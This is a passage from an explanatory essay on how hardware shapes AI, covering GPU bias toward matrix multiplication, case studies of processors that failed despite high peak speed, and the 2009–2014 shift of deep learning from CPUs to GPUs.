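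*FlashAttention-4* describes a kernel that gets around this by calculating some of the exponentials on the general-purpose circuits. It splits $2^x$ into $2^n \times 2^f$, where $n$ is a whole number and $f$ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by $2^n$ only changes the exponent in the computer's representation of a number, and a short polynomial approximates $2^f$. Together with better scheduling, this brought attention to 71% of the B200's peak speed.

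Nvidia then changed the hardware so that the B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that Rubin calculates them two to four times as fast as Blackwell, depending on the number format. The workaround is already becoming unnecessary. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes kernels for low-precision training, reports switching it off on the B300 in one 8-bit setting because it only adds work.

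AMD's engineers instead moved most of the softmax onto the matrix units. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo, 2026) estimates that the softmax for one block takes 2,304 cycles on the MI355X, whatever the number format. The matrix multiplications take 4,096 cycles with 16-bit numbers and 1,024 with 4-bit ones, so quadrupling the matrix speed would make the block only 1.8 times faster. The engineers approximated the exponential with a formula simple enough to merge into the matrix multiplication. Attention with 4-bit numbers then ran 3.2 times as fast as with 16-bit numbers, and the approximation caused less error than the switch to 4-bit numbers.

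Chips take years to design, so chipmakers have to predict which operations customers will need, and the transformer's operations are the safest guess. NVIDIA describes Rubin as an "execution engine for transformer-era AI". On the SIGARCH blog, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg compare the process to the Matthew effect, in which early success brings further advantages.

An architecture that uses only general-purpose circuits still gets faster with each new chip, but it falls further behind architectures built around matrix multiplication. In theory, it would run 1.9 times as fast on Rubin as on the H100, while 16-bit matrix multiplication would run four times as fast and 8-bit nearly nine times. If the price of top GPUs has kept rising by 23% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, Rubin costs about 2.3 times as much as the H100 did. The architecture would then get about 15% less compute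 per dollar on Rubin than it did on the H100 four years earlier.

### Would the neglected architectures have won?

Whether an architecture lost because of hardware depends on how many operations it needs and how long each one takes. Suppose a rival matches a transformer's quality with $k$ times fewer operations, but each takes $p$ times as long on a GPU. If $k$ is greater than $p$, the rival is still faster on GPUs. If $k$ is less than 1, it would be slower even on a neutral chip, one that did every operation equally fast. It has lost the hardware lottery only if $k$ lies between 1 and $p$. For example, with a $k$ of 5 and a $p$ of 31, the rival would be about six times slower than a transformer on Rubin but five times faster on the neutral chip.

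Researchers could measure $k$ on today's GPUs by accepting slow training runs. They would train both architectures at several sizes, with the same data and tuning effort, and compare quality after equal numbers of operations rather than equal training time. If a transformer run cost $1,000, the rival's might cost up to $31,000, which is affordable for small models. The trend across sizes would matter more than any single result, since an advantage in small models can disappear in large ones.

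However, a comparison on the neutral chip favors the rival too much. Matrix multiplication is efficient partly for physical reasons, because each number the chip fetches is used in many calculations. A fair test would therefore also need a design, at least in simulation, for the best chip engineers could build for the rival with the same silicon and power as a GPU. The value of $p$ on that chip would show how much of the GPU's advantage is inherent in matrix multiplication.

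Mamba offers the best partial evidence. Adapting it to matrix units lowered its quality somewhat, but Lahoti and colleagues report that large models now combine attention with layers such as Mamba-2's and match pure transformers much more efficiently. This suggests that researchers can often find a matrix version of a good idea, although finding this one took two experts in GPU-friendly algorithms, Gu and Dao.

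Ideas that can't be expressed as matrix operations are harder to judge. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give the example of networks that follow a branching path of decisions, so each input uses only a small part of a layer. Some ideas like this may have lost the hardware lottery. So far, there is evidence that hardware has changed the details of successful architectures and delayed some of their rivals, but not that GPUs have kept a much better architecture out of use.

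### Matrix multiplication on other companies' chips

Defenders of today's chips can argue that matrix multiplication is general enough for the bias to do little harm. Models of text, images and sound all rely on it, and programmers can rewrite many other calculations as matrix multiplication. For scientific computing, the matrix units in Nvidia's Rubin can emulate 32-bit matrix multiplication by making several passes with less precise numbers. This reaches 400 trillion operations a second, three times the speed of the chip's general-purpose circuits.

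Other companies' chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are also built around matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues put the 16-bit ratio at 32 to 1 for AMD's MI355X and 62.5 to 1 for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. These ratios are about twice what the table's method would give, because Wu and colleagues count a combined multiplication and addition on the ordinary circuits as one operation. A model that suits Nvidia's GPUs therefore usually suits its rivals' chips too, so designing models around GPUs does more to keep AI reliant on matrix multiplication than to protect Nvidia from competitors.

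The kernels are still specific to one vendor's GPUs. FlashAttention-3, written for Nvidia's H100, has some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate. On AMD's GPUs, the fetching groups would take up a full share of registers without doing arithmetic, so AMD's engineers had to schedule the work differently.

A device that is best at operations other than matrix multiplication would have to run models that researchers have spent years designing to avoid those operations. Even a device that multiplied matrices almost instantly would speed up models less than its specification suggests. In the GPT-2 measurement, softmax took 22% of the running time, so instant matrix multiplication would make the model at most 4.5 times faster. For a larger speedup, the device's maker would have to speed up softmax too or persuade developers to use architectures without it, such as Mamba-2.

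## Processors that were strong on paper and lacked software

Several companies have built processors with high peak speeds that ordinary programs couldn't reach. Most of these chips had problems other than software, such as late delivery, high prices or too few customers, and some had excellent software, though people often blame weak software when such a chip fails.

### The i860, Itanium and the limits of compilers

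A processor loses time whenever an instruction has to wait for data. Most fast processors reduce the loss by reordering instructions while a program runs, so that when one instruction is waiting for main memory, the chip runs later ones that don't depend on it. This reordering takes complicated circuits, and Intel twice built processors that left much of it to the compiler, which has to choose the order before the program starts.

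The i860, a processor from 1989, could in theory do 80 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) a second. To reach that speed, a program had to start an addition and a multiplication together, fetch data at the same time and collect each result several instructions later. Programmers who wrote every instruction by hand got about 40 million operations a second, and code from most compilers barely reached 10 million, if at all.

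Experts did even better on very regular programs. In June 1994 the world's fastest supercomputer, at Sandia National Laboratories, had 3,680 i860s and reached 78% of its peak speed on the test used to rank supercomputers, which consists mostly of matrix arithmetic. Few buyers ran such regular programs. Intel also launched the 486, which ran existing PC software, within weeks of the i860. Andy Grove, then Intel's chief executive, later admitted that promoting both chips had confused customers. Intel dropped the i860 in the mid-1990s.

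Itanium was a much bigger bet on compilers. Intel and HP announced the project in 1994, and many people expected the chip to eventually replace x86, the instruction set of PC processors. In HP's simulations, the new design ran more than twice as fast as a conventional one. HP's Schlansker and Rau wrote in *EPIC* that the approach "could rival RISC in terms of impact", referring to the simplified instruction sets that had transformed processor design in the 1980s.

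In *A Critical Look at IA-64*, the compiler specialist Hopkins (2000) described what Itanium's compiler would have to do. It had to pack instructions in threes, mark which ones could run at the same time, and fill any unusable slot with an instruction that does nothing. When a program might take either of two branches, the compiler could have the chip execute both and discard one set of results. It could also have the chip load data before it was clear whether the program would need them, but then it had to add a check and recovery code in case the early load went wrong.

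Itanium relied on the compiler to schedule instructions in advance, which didn't help when data arrived unexpectedly late. Suppose a program loads two values, adds a number to the first and uses the second to find a third. If the first value isn't in the chip's fast memory, an ordinary processor postpones the addition and carries on with the third value. Itanium could request the third value but then had to stop until the first arrived, and fetching it from main memory could take hundreds of cycles. The compiler couldn't plan around these delays because it couldn't know which loads would be slow.

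Hopkins also estimated how much longer Itanium programs would be than x86 ones:

$$1.5 \times 1.33 \times 1.33 \times 1.1 \times 1.1 \times 1.15 \times 1.3 \approx 4.8$$

Hopkins estimated that programs would be about four times as long on Itanium as on x86. The estimate accounted for x86's compact instructions and Itanium's larger ones, as well as empty slots, code duplicated at branches, checks, extra address calculations and the compiler's own optimizations. Longer programs overflow a chip's fast memory, which causes more of the delays that Itanium handled badly. Hopkins worked for IBM, a competitor, and was writing before the chip went on sale, but the concern about compilers proved justified. Itanium did well on regular floating-point programs and poorly on less predictable ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later said that the compilers it needed were "basically impossible to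 write".

Customers also wanted to run their old x86 programs. The first Itanium had circuits for running them, but they were very slow. The Register's *Benchmarks* reports that in tests by Tweakers.net, a 667 MHz Itanium ran x86 code about as fast as a 75 to 100 MHz Pentium, a PC chip from the mid-1990s.

Intel's software later did better than these circuits at running x86 code. In *IA-32 Execution Layer*, Baraz, Devor and colleagues describe a translator from 2003 that converts x86 code as a program runs. It translates each short block quickly, counts how often the program uses it, and retranslates the most used blocks more carefully. On standard integer tests, x86 programs averaged 65% of the speed of programs compiled for Itanium, ranging from 39% to 104%. In three broader comparisons, a 1.5 GHz Itanium 2 ran x86 code at 99% to 133% of the speed of a 1.6 GHz Xeon, Intel's x86 server chip.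 But Intel was already selling Xeons with about twice that clock speed, so customers who mainly ran old programs had little reason to buy an Itanium.

In 2000 the research firm IDC forecast that customers would buy $28 billion of Itanium servers in 2004. They bought 33,623 machines for $1.5 billion, according to Computable's *Verkoop Itanium servers ver beneden peil* (2005). The forecast came during the dot-com boom, so some of the shortfall reflects general optimism about servers. But by 2011, 95% of the Itanium chips sold were going to HP, according to EEJournal (2011), and Microsoft and the Linux company Red Hat were withdrawing Itanium support from their operating systems. Intel shipped the last Itaniums in 2021.

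The hardware was also partly to blame. Intel and HP had planned to deliver the first Itanium in 1998, but it arrived in 2001 with a weak memory system. Itanium 2 fixed much of the memory problem a year later and sales rose, but customers still bought only about 55,000 Itanium servers in 2007, compared with 8.4 million x86 servers. Since sales stayed low after the hardware improved, software was probably the more lasting obstacle.

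Itanium's compiler problems are less of a warning for AI than they might seem, because the operations in a neural network are mostly regular and a compiler can plan them well in advance. Makers of signal-processing chips have long had success with bundles of instructions like Itanium's, as speakers on a 2008 panel of chip designers pointed out (Halfhill, 2008, *Microprocessor Hits and Misses*).

### Cell and its local memories

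Sony, Toshiba and IBM designed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3 games console, which went on sale in 2006. The full chip had one ordinary core and eight small ones. Together, the small cores could do about 205 billion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, more than four times the peak of a fast dual-core PC processor of that year.

Most processors automatically keep recently used data in fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits. Cell's small cores had no such mechanism. Each had 256 kilobytes of local memory for both its program and its data, and programmers had to write commands to copy everything in and out.

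In matrix multiplication, for example, suppose a core works on tiles of 64 by 64 numbers, each of which fills 16 kilobytes, the most that one transfer could carry. At full speed, the core takes about 20 microseconds to multiply two tiles. If all eight cores share the connection to main memory equally, fetching the next two tiles takes about 10 microseconds. A programmer who schedules the fetch during the current multiplication loses no time. If the program instead fetches the tiles before multiplying them, each step takes 30 microseconds, and the chip loses a third of its speed.

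Game studios had to do this for every part of a game they wanted to run on the small cores. Mark Cerny, who led the design of the PlayStation 4, estimated in 2013 that a studio needed six to twelve months to get basic graphics running on the PlayStation 3, and one or two months on the PlayStation 4. Sony still sold more than 87 million PlayStation 3s. Studios put up with the work because a popular console guaranteed them customers and because every console had the same chip. For the PlayStation 4, Sony chose an x86 processor from AMD.

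Cell was also a technical success in scientific computing. In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first to exceed a petaflop, or a thousand trillion floating-point operations a second, on the standard ranking test. It combined 12,960 Cell chips with AMD processors and reached about 75% of its theoretical peak. Programmers had to divide their code among three kinds of core, each with its own compiler. A national laboratory could put in this effort for a few important programs, but most other customers couldn't.

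IBM gave up on the next version of Cell in 2009. Cell had limited appeal partly because it was hard to program. Its programmers had to manage small local memories by hand, but so did GPU programmers, so this requirement alone doesn't explain why Cell lost. Production volume also mattered. The PlayStation's chip was slow with the 64-bit numbers that scientists often need, so IBM had to make a separate version for Roadrunner, without the console's huge sales to pay for it. Nvidia could sell nearly the same GPU to both gamers and scientists.

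### Alpha and the economics of volume

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) launched its Alpha processor in 1992. It ran at 150 MHz or more when Intel's fastest PC chip ran at 66 MHz. Alpha had good compilers and its own versions of Unix and Windows, but most Windows programs existed only for x86.

DEC built a translator called FX!32 to run x86 programs on Alpha. A program ran slowly at first, while FX!32 carried out its x86 instructions one by one and recorded which parts it used. *DIGITAL FX!32*, a paper in DEC's technical journal, explains that the translator then converted those parts into Alpha code in the background, so that the time this took didn't make the program unresponsive. The next time the user opened the program, it ran faster. On a 500 MHz Alpha, translated programs ran about as fast as the originals did on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, then one of Intel's best chips, and about half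 as fast as programs compiled for Alpha.

This was impressive, but it gave people with x86 programs no reason to buy an Alpha, because a cheaper PC ran those programs just as fast. Alpha's lead was also shrinking. Gwennap (1999) reported that December that Intel's Pentium III Xeon and AMD's Athlon had come close to Alpha on a standard test of whole-number arithmetic and had overtaken every other workstation chip of Alpha's type.

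Volume explains much of the change. If a company spends $300 million designing a processor and sells 300,000 of them, the price of each chip has to cover $1,000 of design costs. If it sells 100 million, the price has to cover only $3. Intel's higher volume let it pay for larger design teams and better factories while charging less. DEC agreed in 1997 to sell its chip factory to Intel, and Compaq bought the rest of the company in 1998. Windows for Alpha ended in 1999. Two years later Compaq decided to abandon Alpha in favor of Itanium, even though Alpha had working software and Itanium still lacked it.

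Software still had an indirect effect. Intel sold so many chips partly because people wanted to run x86 programs, and the revenue helped it close the gap in speed. Alpha's high price was therefore partly due to lock-in.

### Lisp machines and the Connection Machine

Lisp machines were 1980s workstations built to run the AI language Lisp. Their processors checked the type of each piece of data while doing arithmetic on it, which sped up Lisp programs. Their software was among the best of its time. But ordinary workstations improved quickly and cost much less, and better compilers let them run Lisp well. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, and Symbolics, the leading maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

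Thinking Machines, founded in 1983, built the Connection Machine for AI research. The first model had 65,536 tiny processors that each handled one bit at a time and all carried out the same instruction. The company supplied versions of LISP, C and Fortran that let a programmer apply one operation to a whole collection of data. These languages worked well for regular problems, but existing programs needed rewriting. By 1991 Thinking Machines had switched to ordinary workstation processors, and a machine built from them topped the first official ranking of supercomputers in 1993. The company still went bankrupt in 1994, after the US military research agency DARPA, which had helped customers buy its machines, reduced its support.

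### Xeon Phi, Graphcore and Gaudi

Intel launched Xeon Phi in 2012 as a rival to GPUs for scientific computing and later promoted it for AI. Its main selling point was that programmers could recompile existing code for its roughly 60 small x86 cores instead of rewriting it in CUDA. But each core reached full speed only if it processed eight 64-bit numbers at once. A program that used one core and processed one number at a time could reach at most 1/480 of the chip's peak speed. Programmers therefore had to reorganize their code much as they would have for a GPU.

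Xeon Phi's most prominent use was in China's Tianhe-2, which contained 48,000 of the chips and was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. In 2017 Intel canceled the next version, which was due to use a manufacturing process that was years late. When Intel withdrew the existing models, it told customers that demand had shifted to its other products. Nvidia's GPUs were also improving rapidly at neural networks, so better software would probably not have saved Xeon Phi.

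Graphcore, a British start-up founded in 2016, designed a chip with more than a thousand small cores and put memory beside each one. Its compiler planned every exchange of data between the cores in advance. The second version, from 2020, held 900 megabytes on the chip and could read this memory far faster than a GPU reads its main memory. But language models were growing quickly. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so storing it entirely in on-chip memory would take about 390 Graphcore chips. Developers could keep data in slower memory outside the chip, but they would then lose much of the speed advantage.

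Investors valued Graphcore at about $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it had revenue of only $2.7 million and lost about $205 million. It blamed US export rules when it cut back its business in China in 2023, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. Graphcore had to build a whole set of software with a small fraction of Nvidia's money, but its chip also had limited memory, which programmers couldn't fix.

Intel's Gaudi is the clearest recent case in which a company itself blamed software. Intel bought the chip's designer, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion in 2019. Gaudi 3, released in 2024, had 1.9 times the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, and Intel estimated that a set of eight cost two-thirds as much as a comparable system. By that estimate, Gaudi 3 offered about 2.8 times the peak 16-bit speed per dollar. The advantage fell to 1.4 times with 8-bit numbers, which Gaudi 3 processed no faster than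 16-bit ones.

Gaudi attracted few buyers despite a nearly threefold advantage on paper. Intel had aimed for $500 million of Gaudi sales in 2024, less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. That October its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that Intel would miss the target because of the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and problems with "software ease of use". Buyers also had reason to doubt the product's future. Intel planned to replace Gaudi with a GPU called Falcon Shores, so a customer who adapted programs to Gaudi might soon have to adapt them again. In early 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores.

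### How AMD and Apple kept old programs running

By 2003 servers needed processors with 64-bit memory addresses, because 32-bit addresses limit a program to four gigabytes of memory. Itanium provided them through a new instruction set, while AMD added 64-bit instructions and extra registers to x86. AMD's Opteron chip ran old 32-bit programs at full speed, so customers could buy it as a good 32-bit server chip and adopt 64-bit software later.

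Much of that software took time to arrive. *Wither Itanium?* (Joyce, 2005) reports that Microsoft released its main Windows versions for 64-bit x86 only in April 2005, two years after Opteron's launch. An Itanium customer would have faced a similar wait while using a machine that ran existing programs badly. AMD's chips could gain users before the new software was ready, which avoided the usual problem of buyers and programmers waiting for each other.

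Intel could have added 64-bit features to x86 itself. Slashdot's *Chip Designers Recall the Big AMD-Intel Battle Over x86-64 Support* quotes former Intel engineer Robert Colwell, who said the company decided against it for marketing reasons, to protect Itanium. The New York Times reported in February 2004 that many executives and analysts had long expected competition from AMD to force Intel to change course. Intel adopted AMD's instructions later that year.

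Apple made a bigger change in November 2020, when it began selling Macs with its own M1 processor, which uses the Arm instruction set instead of x86. Apple's translator, Rosetta 2, converts most of an x86 program before the user first runs it and translates the rest as the program runs. x86 processors have stricter rules than Arm ones about the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to another. Enforcing those rules in software would slow programs down, so Apple gave the M1 a mode that follows them. AMD's switch to 32-thread groups in the MI455X should help CUDA code in a similar way.

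On the single-core Geekbench test, an M1 scored 1,687 with programs compiled for it and 1,313 with translated ones, or 78% as much. Even the lower score was higher than that of any Intel Mac then on sale. If translated programs run at a share $u$ of native speed, old programs run faster on a new chip only if its native speed is more than $1/u$ times that of the old chip.

| Chip and method | Share of native speed for old programs | Native advantage needed to match the old chip |
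|---|---|---|
| Alpha with FX!32 | About 50% | 2.0 times |
| Itanium 2 with Intel's translator | 65% | 1.5 times |
| Apple M1 with Rosetta 2 | 78% | 1.3 times |
| AMD Opteron, no translation | 100% | None |

The percentages come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. Alpha ran native code about twice as fast as the Pentium Pro, which was just enough to break even, while the M1's native advantage was well above what it needed to break even.

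Apple also controlled which Macs its customers could buy, whereas DEC could not stop anyone from buying a PC. Apple stopped selling Intel Macs by 2023, so developers knew that all future Mac buyers would have the new chips, and most developers soon released native versions of their software. Apple treats Rosetta 2 as temporary and has said it will fully support it only through macOS 27.

### Which failures software explains

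One way to judge how much software mattered is to ask whether a chip would have succeeded with excellent software and the same hardware, price and release date. The answers are partly guesswork, and some are much less certain than others.

| Processor | Likely effect of excellent software | Main competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| i860 | Decisive | Intel's own 486 |
| Itanium | Probably decisive after 2002 | Late delivery and a slow first version |
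| Gaudi | Large | Uncertainty about later products |
| Cell, outside consoles | Moderate | No mass-market version suited to science |
| Xeon Phi | Moderate | Better GPUs and late manufacturing |
| Graphcore | Uncertain | Too little fast memory and less money than Nvidia |
| Alpha | Small | Price and production volume |
| Lisp machines | Small | Cheaper workstations |
| Connection Machine | Small | Loss of government support |

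Software was probably decisive in only two or three of the nine cases. That proportion is weak evidence about new processors in general, because these nine are famous failures, with prominent backers, bold promises and, in most cases, a good story. Many other processors failed and were mostly forgotten. In the 2008 discussion that Halfhill recorded, David Patterson, a leading computer architect, admitted that he had completely forgotten Motorola's 88000 and was unsure what AMD's 29000 had been.

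Looking only at failures can also make a common weakness seem like a cause. Suppose 90 of 100 processors with poor software fail, and so do 85 of 100 with good software. More than half of the failed processors would then have poor software, even though improving it would have saved very few of them. A fairer study would take every processor presented at a conference such as Hot Chips, rate its software at launch and follow its sales. It would include chips that succeeded despite poor early software and those that Halfhill's panel discussed under other headings. Dave Ditzel, the former head of the chip company Transmeta, blamed its troubles largely on a factory problem that stopped shipments for a year.

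The nine cases aren't independent. Intel made four of the processors, and several of the others lost to cheap, mass-produced x86 chips. Ordinary processors improved so quickly over those decades that a new processor with immature software could lose its advantage within a few years. If established processors improved more slowly, programmers would have more time to develop software for a new one.

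None of these processors delivered close to 20 times the performance per dollar of the alternatives available to its customers. Alpha was about twice as fast, and Gaudi's advantage was less than threefold even on paper. The cases are therefore useful evidence about devices a few times better than the established ones, but they can't show whether poor software would hold back a device 30 times better.

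## How deep learning moved from CPUs to GPUs, 2009 to 2014

Modern AI has been through one complete change of hardware. In 2009 most researchers trained neural networks on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary programs. By 2014 nearly every team in the leading image-recognition contest used GPUs. The share of teams using them rose from 15% to 83% in one year, but this jump came at least nine years after researchers first ran neural networks on GPUs.

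### Neural networks on gaming cards before CUDA

The 2014 survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* cites a 2004 project by Oh and Jung as an early neural network on a GPU. In 2005, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, described training a network on gaming cards to recognize handwritten digits. The three wrote that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster". Such hardware was expensive and unreliable, lacked libraries and went out of date within a few years. One of them had seen several dedicated-hardware projects fail, including some with analog chips. By contrast, a high-end gaming card cost only $200 to $500, and each new generation ran the old code faster.

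The cards were awkward to program because the researchers had to write each calculation as a small program for coloring the pixels of a triangle. Training a two-layer network took about 20 of these programs. On their largest network, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as their basic CPU program. But Intel's tuned math library sped up the CPU program by a factor of 2.2, so the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast as the tuned CPU code. A card from ATI, then Nvidia's main rival, was seven times as fast as the basic program, but its 24-bit numbers were so imprecise that the network made about twice as many errors.

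Steinkraus and colleagues chose neural networks partly because other methods needed too much memory access to run well on a GPU. One method they rejected, the support vector machine, won the first ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2010. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) showed how to turn convolution, which slides small filters across an image, into matrix multiplication. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007.

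### Speedups of up to 150 times

The first widely noticed results came from Stanford, where Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained networks on unlabeled images using an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008. Their paper, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared the card with a dual-core CPU running a highly tuned matrix library.

Moving data to and from the GPU was the main difficulty. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. The researchers therefore kept all the network's parameters in the GPU's memory and transferred training examples in large batches. The table shows how long each chip took to process a million examples.

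| Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GPU | GPU's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

The GPU was 5 to 15 times faster on other kinds of model. Training a four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day on the GPU instead of several weeks. Earlier networks of this type typically had two to four million parameters.

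In April 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, reported even larger speedups in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, where convolutions ran 125 to 150 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU. His network classified 58% of test images correctly, compared with about 65% for his best result with other methods.

GPUs soon improved results as well as speed. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Ciresan et al., 2010) reported that GPUs trained large networks more than 40 times faster than CPUs. A plain network trained with a decades-old method set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.35%. The paper suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. In 2011, networks that Ciresan's group had trained on GPUs won a contest to recognize German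 traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.56%, about half the human rate of 1.16%.

### Intel's reply

Intel disputed the size of these speedups. In June 2010 twelve of its engineers published *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim et al., 2010), which compared the GTX 280 with Intel's four-core Core i7 960. They tuned 14 common calculations for both chips and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. It was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster at convolution. Its largest advantage was in detecting collisions between objects, where it was 14.9 times faster, and the CPU was faster on two of the 14 calculations. The engineers attributed the larger claimed speedups mainly to comparisons between tuned GPU code and untuned CPU code.

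Intel had an obvious interest in the result, but the method favored GPUs in one respect by leaving out the time needed to move data to the card. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) describes a Georgia Tech paper from around the same time that also examined the limits of GPU speedups.

The 72.6-fold speedup that Raina and colleagues measured at Stanford and the 3.9-fold speedup that Lee and colleagues measured at Intel can both be right. Each training step in the Stanford experiment takes five large matrix multiplications, or about 450 million operations per example for the largest model. By that count, the GPU performed about 260 billion operations a second and the CPU only 3.6 billion, about 7% of its theoretical peak. Lee and colleagues reached 94 billion on matrix multiplication with a four-core CPU. If the Stanford program had run at that speed on a CPU, the GPU would have been only 2.8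 times faster. Most of the measured gap therefore came from an older CPU and from software that used it badly, even with a good matrix library.

Nvidia gladly publicized Intel's figures. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) notes that the GPU tested was more than a year older than the CPU. Nvidia also asked whether Intel's tuning resembled what ordinary programmers do, according to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*.

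That objection matters for adoption because researchers choose between the programs they can run. In the earlier switching formula, ignoring price differences, $k$, the GPU's advantage with good software on both sides, was about three or four. But $u$, the share of that advantage that users received, was well above 1 because the available software suited the GPU better than the CPU. A new device today would usually start with a $u$ far below 1.

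### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's 12 GPUs

In 2012 Google instead used CPUs, connecting 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores to train a network with about a billion connections on 10 million images from YouTube. After about three days of training, some of the network's artificial neurons responded to faces and cats, although nobody had labeled the images.

A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, reproduced the result on three servers, each with four Nvidia GTX 680 gaming cards. Training a network with a billion parameters took a couple of days. In a slightly larger network, the best neuron identified images of faces with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. With 16 servers, the researchers trained a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days, though it was slightly worse at recognizing faces and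 cats.

Estimates of the difference in cost vary widely.

| Source of estimate | Google's CPU cluster | Three GPU servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired, as reported by The Register | $1 million | $20,000 | 50 to 1 |
| Oberlin, of Nvidia | $5 million | $33,000 | 150 to 1 |

The Register (2013) gives the $20,000 figure beside a description of the 16-server system, but the figure can only apply to the smaller system. The 16-server system had 64 GPUs, which alone would have cost more than $25,000 at the price of over $400 each given in SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*. *Accelerating Understanding* (Oberlin, 2014) also compares power use, with 600 kilowatts for the CPUs and 4 for the GPUs, which is again 150 to 1.

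Even the lower ratio exaggerates how much better the GPUs were. At the speed Lee and colleagues measured, 16,000 cores could do about 376 trillion operations a second, while twelve GTX 680s could do about 12 trillion with well-tuned code. On this estimate, Google's cluster had about 30 times the arithmetic capacity of the GPU servers but took roughly as long, though its cores may have been slower than Intel's test chip. Most of the saving must have come from using the hardware more efficiently.

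Communication between machines was a large part of the problem. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying a gigabyte of parameters to another machine would take at least eight seconds over ordinary Ethernet, while a GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image. They connected a few powerful machines with InfiniBand, a much faster network.

The six researchers also had to adapt the model to the chip. Their first kernel for the main calculation reached only 300 billion operations a second on a GPU capable of more than a trillion. They then rearranged the network so that groups of neurons took input from the same part of an image, which turned the calculation into many ordinary matrix multiplications. The new kernels ran at 700 to 885 billion operations a second. One of the researchers worked for Nvidia. The team found the programming so difficult that they suggested somebody should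 package such code as a library.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

The result that persuaded most researchers came from ImageNet's annual contest and required only two gaming cards. In the contest, which began in 2010, every team had the same 1.2 million training images and had to sort new images into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per image. The winning entries in 2010 and 2011 did not use neural networks and had error rates of 28% and 26%.

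In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky entered the ImageNet competition with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 GPUs. The winning version had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network was too big for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the neurons on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. While the GPUs trained on one batch of images, the CPU prepared altered copies of the next. The team published its GPU code and predicted that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

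Milakov, in *Deep Learning with GPUs*, a set of Nvidia slides, shows how quickly other teams followed.

| Contest | Teams using GPUs | Winning error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | None shown | 28% |
| 2011 | None shown | 26% |
| 2012 | 15% | 15% |
| 2013 | 83% | 11% |
| 2014 | 95% | 7% |

The adoption curve is flat for two years, rises by 68 percentage points in one year and then levels off. The figures come from a company that sells GPUs, but other accounts are consistent with them. KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, a history of the contest, reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 and almost all in 2014 used the same broad type of network as AlexNet.

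The curve probably overstates how fast the whole field changed. Contest entrants have more reason than most to copy the previous winner, and some of the GPU teams may have been newcomers rather than existing teams that had switched. In 2013 and 2014, Nvidia also provided hardware to teams that needed it, according to NVIDIA (2015). This was the kind of early subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe.

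Nvidia first released cuDNN, its specialized library for deep learning, in September 2014, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Ramps Up GPU Deep Learning Performance*. It connected to Caffe, a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, and to others such as Torch and Theano. The year before, 83% of ImageNet teams had already used GPUs, using Nvidia's CUDA and matrix library, along with code that other researchers had shared. cuDNN therefore can't be why these teams switched, but it made GPUs much easier to use and gave people another reason to stay with Nvidia.

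### The years of delay

Most ImageNet teams adopted GPUs in 2013, years after the hardware was ready. CUDA had been released in 2007, the Stanford speedups had been reported in 2009, and the cards that trained AlexNet had been on sale since 2010.

Old CPU software doesn't seem to have caused much of this delay. Most computer-vision researchers thought large neural networks were a dead end and didn't want to train them, so a GPU that trained networks 70 times faster had little value to them. They believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, using their understanding of the task. According to a later introduction to the AlexNet paper, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks. Large labeled datasets were also new, and without them a faster chip was of limited use.

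A new device with excellent software could still face a similar delay. If it is best at something other than matrix multiplication, researchers may not want it until someone shows that a model suited to it can outperform the usual ones.

### Why the change was fast, and what has changed since

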